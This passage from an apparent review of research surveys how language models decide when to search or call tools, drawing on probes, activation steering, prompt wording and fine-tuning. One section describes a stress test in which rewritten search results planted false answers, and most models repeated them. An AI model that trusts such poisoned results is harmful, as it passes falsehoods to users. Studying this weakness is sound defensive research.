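Zeng and colleagues used almost the opposite definition. They had the model attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools and counted the problem as within its ability if at least one attempt succeeded. A problem with a 1% solve rate would almost certainly count as within the model's ability by their rule and as needing a tool by Cheng and colleagues' rule. Zeng and colleagues also grouped the problems by solve rate and found that tool use did not fall as expected when the solve rate rose, so the weak link between need and action does not depend on the strict label.

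#### Linear probes

To look for a signal of need, Cheng and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the tool is necessary = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose w and b to fit a set of labelled questions, then test the probe on other questions. The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state in that direction raises the predicted need.

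Cheng and colleagues trained such probes for every layer of each model (the stages through which it processes text) and for each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the score exceeded 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers of most models, but on factual questions it did so in far fewer places. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model they tested separately, the score reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40% on factual questions.

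Hard arithmetic often looks hard because it has more digits or steps, while a question about an obscure fact can look much like one about a famous fact. Another weakness is that the factual questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as those about swallowing watermelon seeds. A model that fails such a question has often learned a common falsehood, rather than never having seen the fact. Many of these falsehoods also appear on the web, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether searching corrected the answers. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor substitute for questions about the obscure or recent facts that people usually look up.

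#### From the signal to the decision

A second set of probes predicted whether the model was about to use the tool, and worked well almost everywhere. Cheng and colleagues then compared the direction for need with the direction for action by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers of the two Qwen models, the directions were fairly similar on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, which produce the model's next word, they were nearly at right angles. In the 70-billion-weight model, the final similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

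Cheng and colleagues conclude that the signal of need has little effect on the decision to search at the point where it matters. The right angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The loss of the earlier similarity in the Qwen models is stronger evidence.

They also traced individual questions through two of the models. In most errors, the probe correctly predicted whether a search was needed, but the model did the opposite. In many of these cases, the probe's prediction was close to 0 or 1, so a borderline signal does not explain them.

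Finally, they made each model follow the probe by forcing or blocking the token that starts a tool call. The table compares the resulting mismatch with the mismatch from the model's own choices. It also shows the mismatch if the model had never used the tool, calculated from the share of all questions marked as needing it.

| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Never using the tool | Obeying the probe |
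|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | about 14% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | about 26% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | about 41% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | about 28% | 15.9% |

Taking the calculator away from Qwen3-8B would have removed most of the mismatch on arithmetic, so much of what Cheng and colleagues call a gap between knowing and doing is, for this model, a general tendency to use the calculator. Removing the calculator would still be a bad policy, because every remaining error would be a problem the model cannot solve reliably. Llama-3.1-8B gives much stronger evidence of a gap on arithmetic. Its choices were barely better than never using the calculator, although its hidden state held enough information to cut the mismatch by more than half.

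### How far the signal is self-knowledge

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found an even stronger signal. Across six open models, their probes had a 0.89 to 0.96 chance of ranking a task that needed a tool above one that did not, compared with Wu and colleagues' average of 0.60 for users' questions. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference, since Sun and colleagues deliberately varied the difficulty of theirs. The easy tasks included naming the capital of France, and the hard ones included multiplying numbers in the trillions and answering questions about invented people and events. A probe can do well on such tasks by detecting long numbers or unfamiliar names.

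*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether probes detect a model's own limits or only the general difficulty of a question. Hidden-state probes ranked an item that the model failed above one that it got right with probability 0.58 to 0.72. Counting how many of five other models failed the same item raised that probability to between 0.86 and 0.93. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found only modest self-knowledge when they compared two models.

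A developer can still use a probe that mostly detects difficulty, since hard questions are often worth a search. The probe will be less useful where one model's knowledge differs from that of other models, for instance because its training data covered one country's politics unusually well.

### Changing the decision from inside

If the hidden state contains a direction for action, pushing the state along that direction should change how often the model searches. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) did this in five open models without changing the weights or the prompt.

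They began by measuring each model's tendency to use a tool. In most of the models, every tool call opens with the same special token, so one reading of the question is enough to get the probability that the model will write this token first. They measured this for a few thousand questions about obscure facts, arithmetic, and the handling of words and dates. For each type of question, they took the tenth with the highest probability and the tenth with the lowest. The average hidden state of the first group minus that of the second gives the direction, v:

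v = average hidden state when a call is likely − average hidden state when a call is unlikely

While the model works on a new question, the method adds a multiple of v to the hidden state in one layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v

A positive α encourages tool use, a negative α discourages it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The method doesn't need labels for which questions require a tool, so it finds a direction for the model's tendency to call a tool, which may have little to do with whether the question requires one.

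As α rose, Qwen3-4B's call rate climbed from near zero to over 90% with some tools. The other models, including one that had started at 83%, also moved from almost never using tools to almost always using them. At the highest values of α, some models wrote malformed calls or tried to call tools that did not exist.

Chen and colleagues then let the models search the live web for answers to 200 questions from PopQA, the collection that *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced. They drew these questions, such as which sport Miroslav Milutinović plays, from the tenth of the collection whose subjects have the least-read Wikipedia pages. Qwen3-4B answered 29% correctly without searching. With steering, it answered 56% correctly and searched about 1.1 times per question. Adding a prompt that encouraged searching raised accuracy only to 58%.

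This shows that the model had been searching far too little on these questions, but not that steering made it choose well when to search. On questions this obscure, almost any increase in searching would help. A better test is whether the extra searches go to obscure questions more than to famous ones, and Chen and colleagues report that they did. Before steering, Qwen3-4B's tendency to search was almost the same at every level of fame.

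Chen and colleagues also removed the direction from Gemma-4-E4B's hidden states. The model's search rate rose from 95% to 99% on obscure questions and from 69% to 97% on famous ones. They take this as evidence that the direction carries the difference between known and unknown facts. But the removal also pushed both rates close to 100%, which would shrink the gap between them whatever the cause.

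A single direction does not account for the whole decision either. Setting Qwen3-4B's position along the direction to the same value for every question never raised the call rate above 16%, whereas adding to each question's own value produced a rate of 82%. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) finds that directions for tool use have an irregular geometry, and attributes this to information about tools coming from the prompt instead of the weights.

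Chen and colleagues do not report whether adding a random direction of the same length would have had a similar effect. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, ran this check on a similar direction in Qwen3-8B. They derived the direction from coding requests and tested it on 100 pairs of web-search requests. Adding the direction made the model call the search tool in every case where it would otherwise have replied directly, and subtracting it stopped every call. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

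Gong and colleagues also found that asking Qwen3-8B to "write" a function often led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the same function led to a direct reply. They kept only pairs of requests in which changing the verb flipped the decision, so their results do not show how often this happens. Most of the model's tendency to call tools came from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. When they removed that part, the model almost stopped calling tools. The verb and the formatting example both strongly affected the decision, although neither indicates whether the model knows the answer.

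These steering results come from open models that acted without long written reasoning first. Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off in Qwen3-8B, and Chen and colleagues had to bypass it in models that reason before acting. Reasoning gives a model another chance to act on its need for a tool, but the model can still fail to act. When Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models often wrote that they would call one and then made no valid call. The larger model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

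### What this means for prompting and training

A model's search decisions can go wrong in three ways. It may search too often or too rarely overall, its signal of when search is needed may be poor, or a good signal may have too little effect on the decision. Prompting can change how often a model searches fairly easily. Mistral, for example, never searched for the names and terms, although searching would have raised its score by 0.13. Such a model might need little more than a prompt that encourages searching.

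A general reminder to be careful may fix neither of the other two problems. Cheng and colleagues tried a more specific instruction, asking each model to say yes or no to whether it needed a tool before it answered. On arithmetic, this led three of the four models to act against their own reply in only 2% to 5% of cases. But the replies were poor guides to need, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.23, and were much less accurate than a probe's readings. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every factual question.

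Sun and colleagues combined the probe's better signal with the same tendency to stay consistent. They started the model's reply with a sentence stating either that it could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool, depending on what the probe predicted. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of closed models do not have.

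Training can strengthen the link between a model's confidence and its decision to search, provided that it acts on that decision. Teaching a model to state its confidence accurately, as Kadavath and colleagues did, improves an estimate that the model may not use when deciding whether to search. The model may even learn to express doubt instead of searching, like the commercial model that Pathirage and Srijomkwan saw decline to answer without running a search. Labels or rewards for the search call would address this more directly. They would also have to improve the signal of when search is needed, because the signal that Wu and colleagues found was only slightly better than guessing on real users' questions.

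## Experiments that change only the instructions

Rewriting a model's instructions doesn't change its weights, so any change in behaviour comes from the new wording. Several groups used this in 2026 to measure how much a prompt can change a model's use of tools. Some gave their models a search engine. Others used calculators and similar programs, so their results apply to web search only by analogy.

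### Permission to say "I don't know"

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state). Each is paired with an answerable question of similar meaning and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, so a model cannot use style to separate the two halves. For the unanswerable questions, the correct response is to abstain, which includes correcting the premise or asking what the user means.

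To compare costs, they convert everything a model does into tokens:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

tokens per correct answer = total cost of all questions ÷ number of right responses

A justified abstention counts as correct. Suppose a model searches once, reads 1,200 tokens and writes 100. This counts as 900 tokens, with 100 for writing, 300 for reading and 500 for the search. If only half of such responses are correct, that is 1,800 tokens per correct response.

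Xie and colleagues took the weights from the prices of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and a search service that charged $5 per 1,000 queries. The 0.25 is correct at those prices, but the 500 should be about 8,300, because each search cost half a cent, which buys that many written tokens from GPT-4o-mini. The formula therefore makes searching look far cheaper than it was, and a prompt that prevents searches saves more money than its score suggests.

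Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the tokens used per correct answer, from 382 to 765. More than half of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2, a large open model, gained slightly. Search still caused errors in individual cases. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied without search that none exist, but after one search it gave the position of a rock formation in Mauritania.

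They then tried three remedies on six of the models. The first adds a few sentences to the prompt, warning that the question may be unanswerable and allowing the model to reply "I don't know". The second adds five worked examples, including questions about who is US president in 2050 (unknown) and in 2010 (Barack Obama). In the third, the model first classifies the question as answerable or not, with a reminder that difficult does not mean impossible.

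| Prompt | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Permission with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-assessment first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

All three prompts raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, each prompt improves the overall score when at least about one question in eight has no answer. An assistant whose users almost always ask answerable questions would do slightly better without any of the prompts.

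The last column overstates the savings, because the cost per correct answer also falls when more responses count as correct. Multiplying each figure by the share of correct responses gives a rough cost per question, which fell by about 19% with permission, 13% with examples and 2% with self-assessment.

The best prompt also depended on the model. Examples worked best for GPT-4o-mini, raising its abstention from 47.6% to 67.1% but lowering its accuracy by 4 points. Plain permission worked best for Qwen3-235B, raising its abstention from 52.5% to 68.8% with no loss of accuracy. The same permission lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by more than 5 points.

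### What competes with the prompt

A model also reads the retrieved documents, which can counteract the instruction. In Xie and colleagues' tests on unanswerable questions, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when none of the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them did. Questions for which the search returns such documents may be more obviously unanswerable, which could explain part of the gap. But these documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write about what they know. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised abstention by just 3.6 points, less than any of the prompts did.

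With a noisy collection of web pages in place of an up-to-date Wikipedia, the models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct answer, while accuracy fell by about a point and abstention hardly changed. More reasoning had a similar effect. Between the lowest and highest effort settings of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, tokens per correct answer rose from 517 to 1,492. Abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions, which is too small to show much.

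Earlier turns of a conversation can act like examples in a prompt. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the same final questions after up to eight earlier ones. If the earlier questions had no answers, the model abstained about as often as before, or slightly more. If they all had answers, it abstained less often as the conversation grew. A developer who tests a prompt only on single questions would miss this decline.

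A limit on the number of searches applies whether or not the model follows instructions. When o4-mini could search up to three times, it gave the right response to 60.9% of all questions. With a limit of 19 searches, the figure was 60.1% and the cost per correct answer almost doubled.

Xie and colleagues conclude that prompts reduce over-searching but do not fix models' "fundamental inability to search rationally", and suggest that training may. Their results support the first claim, since even with the best prompt the models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. But they did not test training, and none of their three prompts contained a rule about when to search. The experiment therefore shows the effect of permitting models to abstain, but not how well a carefully written search rule would work.

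### The effect of small changes in wording

The instructions around a search rule can change how often a model uses its tools, even when they do not mention tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured this by asking open models the same questions in five wordings. Their tools were programs that analyse molecules, graphs (networks of connected points), music, tables and equations, so the study did not involve web search.

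Qwen3-8B was given five wordings of a question about the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four of them, it called the atom-counting program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the program's output directly into the prompt, the model was right under all five. Across the molecule questions, models that called a program were right at least 97% of the time, so a wording that discouraged calls also lowered accuracy.

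For some models, much of the variation came from the clause that set the answer format. Every wording of the molecule and graph questions asked for an option letter, but the phrasing differed. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of attempts when the prompt ended "Respond with only the option letter". It did so in at least 61% of attempts under each of the other four wordings, one of which ended "Answer with the letter of the correct option only". Taken literally, the first instruction rules out a tool call, because a call contains more than a letter.

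Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by ending every wording with the same sentence. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the wordings that produced the most and the fewest calls.

| Model | Graphs, original wordings | Graphs, same ending | Molecules, original wordings | Molecules, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 9 | 22 | 8 |
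| Phi-4 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 21 | 43 | 35 |

The format clause explains nearly all of the variation in the first two models and little of it in the others. The wordings that encouraged calls also differed across the six models in the main comparison. Agreement between the models' rankings of the five wordings was at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), so a developer cannot assume that a wording that works well on one model will suit another.

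The tool's description also mattered. A second version of the molecule description raised Phi-4's average call rate from 50% to 94% and cut the gap between wordings to 6 points. A third version raised the average to only 64% and left a gap of 30 points.

These swings probably overstate the problem for current search assistants. In the main test, models called tools by writing a line of plain text. When three models used their own built-in format instead, they called a program for every molecule question under every wording, but on mathematics this format widened Qwen3-8B's gap from 9 points to 60. Newer and larger models were also steadier. The Qwen3 models with 14 billion weights or more hardly varied on molecules and graphs, although the older Qwen2.5-72B varied more than any other model.

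A formatting instruction can also replace a search rule. Pathirage and Srijomkwan audited their code and found that GPT-5 mini had received a sentence about formatting its output but never their rule about when to search.

### Needless calls against missed calls

A stricter rule should prevent some needless tool calls, but it may also prevent necessary ones. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested three system prompts on Qwen3-4B: a short "guarded" one, a neutral one and an emphatic "directive" one that spelled out when the model must not call a tool. A call was counted as needless if the prompt offered no tool or only an unsuitable one, and as missed if a suitable tool was available and the request required it, but the model did not use it.

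| System prompt | Needless calls | Missed calls | Needless calls, with reasoning | Missed calls, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 15.7% |
| Neutral | 29.7% | 17.3% | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| Directive | 26.0% | 13.8% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

Without reasoning, the directive prompt produced the fewest needless calls and the guarded prompt the fewest missed ones. Ke and colleagues attribute the directive prompt's missed calls to its prohibition, which the model also applied to requests where a tool was appropriate. This can be only part of the explanation, because the neutral prompt led to even more missed calls. The neutral prompt also led to more needless calls than the directive one, so better wording can sometimes reduce both errors.

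Turning on reasoning had a larger effect than any change of wording. It almost eliminated needless calls, but the model missed 16% to 20% of the calls it should have made. If both kinds of request are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the guarded prompt with reasoning does best. If a missed call is more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless one, the same prompt does better without reasoning.

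Ke and colleagues compare this with a method that corrects the model on individual requests. A probe predicts the error before the model replies, and the method then steers the model towards or away from calling. On Qwen3-4B with the neutral prompt, needless calls fell from 27.1% to 3.4%, and the share of required calls that the model made correctly rose from 75.6% to 91.1%. With the same number of corrections applied to random requests, the figures were 24.3% and 71.1%, so the benefit came largely from choosing which requests to correct.

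The probe's task was easier here than it would be in web search, because the prompt text determines whether a suitable tool is available.

An instruction can instead remove the choice and require a lookup every time. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models split requests into parts and delegate them to copies of themselves that could search the web. In one version, the models had to delegate every part. In the other, they could answer directly, and did so for 21% of the items. Average accuracy on facts from before the models' cutoffs was 0.77 when they had to delegate and 0.74 when they could choose. On later facts, it was 0.66 and 0.64, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 from memory, but found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate the question.

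Requiring models to look things up did not guarantee good searches. When the question was about the book *The Calamity Club*, one model queried its copy for the release year of a film. Stojanovska and colleagues also forbade searches that merely rephrased earlier ones, which brought limited gains.

### Instructions to distrust bad results

A rule about when to search is of little use if the model then relies on whatever it finds. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by altering the results of real web searches. For each of 418 factual questions, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had another model rewrite the search results to support it. For example, when the question asked for the current German chancellor, the rewritten results named Olaf Scholz, who had left office.

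Fourteen models gave the planted answer 68.0% of the time when it appeared in their search results. On questions they could answer correctly without searching, they still gave it 56.4% of the time. All 14 named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the search tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave the planted answer about half the time.

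Yang and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the system prompts of six models. "Compare" told the model to check the central claim in the search results against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to run a differently framed search if the results conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct results | Planted answer given | Change on the same questions |
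|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | −5.3 points |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | −4.0 points |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | −2.9 points |

The last column is the fairest measure because it compares results on the same questions. The third column counts only the runs in which a search returned the planted answer, and the instructions changed which questions those runs covered. In the last column, all three effects are small.

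Compare also changed how the models searched, in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini's searches returned the planted answer in 71% of runs without the instruction and 96% with it. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 90% to 49%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy when the search results were correct also fell, from 90.7% to 71.5%, probably because it was answering more questions from memory. The other five models scored almost the same with and without Compare, so Qwen3-30B accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. A developer who added such a sentence to make a model more careful could unintentionally make it search less.

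Comparing search results with memory helps only if the memory is good. The Compare instruction reduced the share of planted answers from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for fast-changing facts. The Verify instruction preserved accuracy and may work better on the open web. This experiment planted the same wrong answer for a question every time, so a second search could rarely correct the first.

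Models often noticed the problem and gave the planted answer anyway. Two Qwen models that show their full reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the cases where they gave the planted answer. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing and acting in decisions to call a tool.

Training also had small effects when Yang and colleagues used a few hundred examples or questions to teach three of the models to resist bad results. The most consistent method trained the model to prefer a response that resisted the planted answer over one that repeated it, and lowered the rate of planted answers by 1 to 5 points. Another method, which rewarded correct answers, raised that rate in two of the three models. In this comparison, adding a sentence to the prompt worked about as well as training, though larger training runs might do better.

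### The practical case for prompts

Xie and colleagues' instruction permitting the model to abstain is four short sentences long and requires no training data. A developer can test such an instruction on a few hundred questions and release it the same day. If it works badly, the developer can restore the old text, whereas undoing a training run means going back to an earlier set of weights.

Prompts also work on closed models, which include most of the strongest ones. Outsiders cannot use methods such as Ke and colleagues' probe on these models.

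Written rules are also readable, so a pharmacist can check whether an assistant's instructions require it to look up drug interactions, and can object if they do not. Nobody can check this by reading the model's weights. Rules are also easy to move from one model to another, as Amani and colleagues did with OpenAI's search instructions. However, reading a rule does not always reveal its effects. Few people who read "Respond with only the option letter" would guess that it could stop a model from using its tools.

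### Which faults better wording can repair

Some failures in these experiments come from the prompt's wording, such as a format clause that suppresses tool calls or a prompt that gives the model no way to abstain. Developers can find these faults by running the same questions under several wordings and recording how often the model searches and how often it is right. They should test the complete prompt, because a good search rule can fail when someone else adds a sentence about formatting. They should also log the text that reaches the model, because the results can look the same whether the model didn't follow a rule or never received it.

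Other failures come from the method. A rule has the same wording for every question, so it can separate questions only by features that the model recognises. Words such as "latest" are easy to recognise, but questions that need a search usually have no such marker, and models are poor at judging whether a search is needed. A rewritten rule that makes the model search more may therefore add searches on questions that don't need them.

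Developers also have to test rules again whenever the model changes. The same sentence made GPT-5.4-mini rely on search more and Qwen3-30B less, and a developer could not have predicted which would happen from the wording. Testing a rule on a new model is much cheaper than training a model, but a developer who uses a vendor's model may have to do it at short notice when the vendor replaces the old version.

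## Experiments that train models on labelled examples

By testing a model, a developer can find out which obscure facts it lacks, information that a written rule cannot supply, and then train the model on the results. The developer asks the model thousands of questions with search turned off, labels each question by how well the model did, and fine-tunes the model on the labels, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. Early experiments of this kind trained models to admit ignorance, while later ones trained them to search instead.

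### From repeated answers to a training set

Suppose a model attempts each of four questions ten times without search. The table uses invented counts.

| Question | Right answers out of ten | Solve rate | Label at a threshold of 0.5 | Label at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 10 | 1.0 | Known | Known |
| In what year did the Suez Canal open? | 6 | 0.6 | Known | Unknown |
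| Who designed Helsinki's central railway station? | 2 | 0.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who was mayor of Ghent in 1931? | 0 | 0.0 | Unknown | Unknown |

With the lower threshold, the model learns to give the year of the canal's opening from memory, although it is wrong four times in ten. With the higher one, it learns to search. At the costs used earlier, and if searches lead to a right answer 95% of the time, 0.9 is the better threshold. A developer can also use both thresholds and leave out questions that fall between them.

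The developer then writes the reply that the model should give to each question. For a "known" question, this is the correct answer. For an "unknown" one, it is either "I don't know" or a request to search. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token T)]

T is the number of tokens in the desired reply, and each P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, given the question and the earlier tokens. If the reply is a single token that requests a search, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.2. The loss does not depend on why a question has its label, so the model may learn any pattern that predicts the labels.

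### Teaching models to admit ignorance

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, one attempt at every training question. They then trained each model to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if its attempt had succeeded and "I am unsure" if it had failed. They compared these models with copies trained on the same answers without the added words.

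The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated the average precision, which is 100 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. On exam subjects that the training had left out, the largest model scored 77.4, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on one set of unfamiliar factual questions, the 7-billion-weight model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure only self-knowledge.

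Zhang and colleagues also compared training with prompting, using questions that have no valid answer, some of which contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. The trained models declined 87% to 99% of these questions. The original models, with a prompt that allowed them to refuse, declined at most 28%. But the tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

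A variant of the method needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and Zhang and colleagues calculate the entropy of its answers:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. The entropy is zero if all ten attempts agree, and 1.61 if the model gives five different answers twice each. The half of the questions with the higher entropy get the label "unsure". This variant beat the original in all six comparisons on factual questions, but in only two of six on exam questions. Like other consistency checks, it doesn't detect outdated facts, so training would teach the model to be sure of them.

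*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the two-way label into a graded score for each question, based on repeated attempts, and uses the score to decide how strongly the model should learn from that question. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the method to models that read retrieved documents, and trains them to refuse when they still lack the answer.

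### Prompted and trained confidence

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case against relying on prompts. The researchers had open models from the Llama and Mistral families answer questions from 57 school and university subjects, then prompted them to judge each answer as true or false, or to give a probability that it was correct. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, and calibration was no better in more capable models. More capable models were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the best prompted model was still far worse at this than the worst fine-tuned model.

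Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 of the models' answers to questions from 16 other collections and graded each one right or wrong. They then fine-tuned six models, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, to predict the grade. On average, the trained estimate had a 72% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, and its calibration error was 10.8%. The calibration error was 29.9% when they left out a training term that kept each model close to its original behaviour.

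Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the prompts, and adding more examples helped less after about 5,000. Each training run took one to three days of GPU time, so compute is not a strong objection to the method. Asking the model each question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave good calibration but was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also multiplied the compute needed for every question.

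The trained estimates also worked on subjects that were almost absent from the training set. The evidence that they transfer to less similar tasks is weaker. On 62 programming problems, one Llama model's chance of ranking a right solution above a wrong one rose from 57% to 80%, but the model had solved only two of the problems, so the figure means little. Mistral-7B solved 17, and its ranking improved from 66% to 85%.

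Kapoor and colleagues did not give their models a search tool, but a developer could write software that decides when to search based on a model's estimate of whether its answer is correct. This would avoid the mismatch that Cheng and colleagues found between a model signalling that it needs to search and actually searching. However, the model has to draft an answer before the estimate is available.

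### Replacing the refusal with a search

Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, used one-attempt labels to teach the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 when to search. If the model answered a training question correctly, they trained it to give that answer. If it failed, they trained it to write a special token that requests a document, and added a second example in which it answered with the document supplied. They trained on general questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on PopQA, the collection of questions about famous and obscure subjects.

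The adaptive version trained on the SQuAD dataset answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and ran a search on 84% of them. A separate version that always searched answered 36.6% correctly, and one that never searched answered 21.2%. Labruna and colleagues also tested the adaptive version with and without a document, both on the questions it had searched for and on those it had answered directly. The next table shows the results.

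| Questions | Right without a document | Right with a document |
|---|---|---|
| The model asked to search (84%) | 9.9% | 33.4% |
| The model answered directly (16%) | 62.9% | 57.7% |

The model chose well which searches to skip. From these figures, it would have answered about 37.3% of questions correctly if it had searched every time, and about 34.3% if it had skipped the same number of searches at random. It skipped one search in six and was slightly more accurate than if it had always searched. It did about as well as a rule based on each subject's fame, without needing data on fame.

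### Training against tool overuse

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop models from using tools for things they could do alone. It defines the overuse rate as the share of all questions where a model uses a tool but could have answered without one. Its training set has 4,955 questions that combine easy and hard steps and cover mathematics, recent facts and vague requests. The tools let models run code, use a search engine and ask the user for details.

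GPT-4o, rather than the model being trained, divided each question into steps and used the source data to decide which steps needed a tool. The labels therefore have the same weakness as those in Self-RAG, because they do not depend on what the trained model knows. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each choice, which makes the decisions easier to inspect. *AdaSearch* (2025), which also has a supervised variant, describes being able to inspect decisions as important in medicine and finance.

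The table gives the results on 100 questions about changing facts. In the prompted condition, the model received a description of the tools and chose when to use them.

| Model | Prompted: tool calls per question | Prompted: accuracy | Trained: tool calls per question | Trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 49% | 1.00 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.05 | 56% | 1.05 | 67% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 1.19 | 59% | 1.00 | 70% |
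| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.73 | 62% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.08 | 63% | 1.01 | 66% |

Training helped the small models most. After training, they matched GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which made 1.01 calls per question and scored 65% with only a prompt.

The trained models learned to search once and stop, but this test shows little about whether they recognised what they already knew. Qian and colleagues consider one search per question ideal here because the questions involve recent facts. Yet the two smallest models each got 48% right when trained to answer without tools. The trained search agents almost never skipped a search, so they probably searched for many facts that a model of their size could have recalled.

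Across all three domains, Qian and colleagues report 24% less tool use and 37% better performance. Most of the performance gain comes from the vague requests, where the tool asks the user for details. The average relative gain was about 16% on recent facts and 7% on mathematics, where Mistral-Small got worse.

They also tested two of the models on MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts that they had not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06 per question, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. Better search decisions cannot explain all of the gain, since training the model to reason without tools had already raised its accuracy from 12.4% to 21.7%. The test may also have been small, as the percentages are consistent with only 97 questions.

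The same model's overuse rate fell from 66% to 38% on school arithmetic, which was also absent from the training set. The rate hardly changed on competition mathematics (35.6% to 35.2%), which was in the training set, even though the number of calls per question fell by more than half. The model made fewer repeated calls but still ran code for calculations such as 30 × 40 / 2 "to ensure the accuracy" of its work.

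### A longer prompt, a probe and fine-tuning compared

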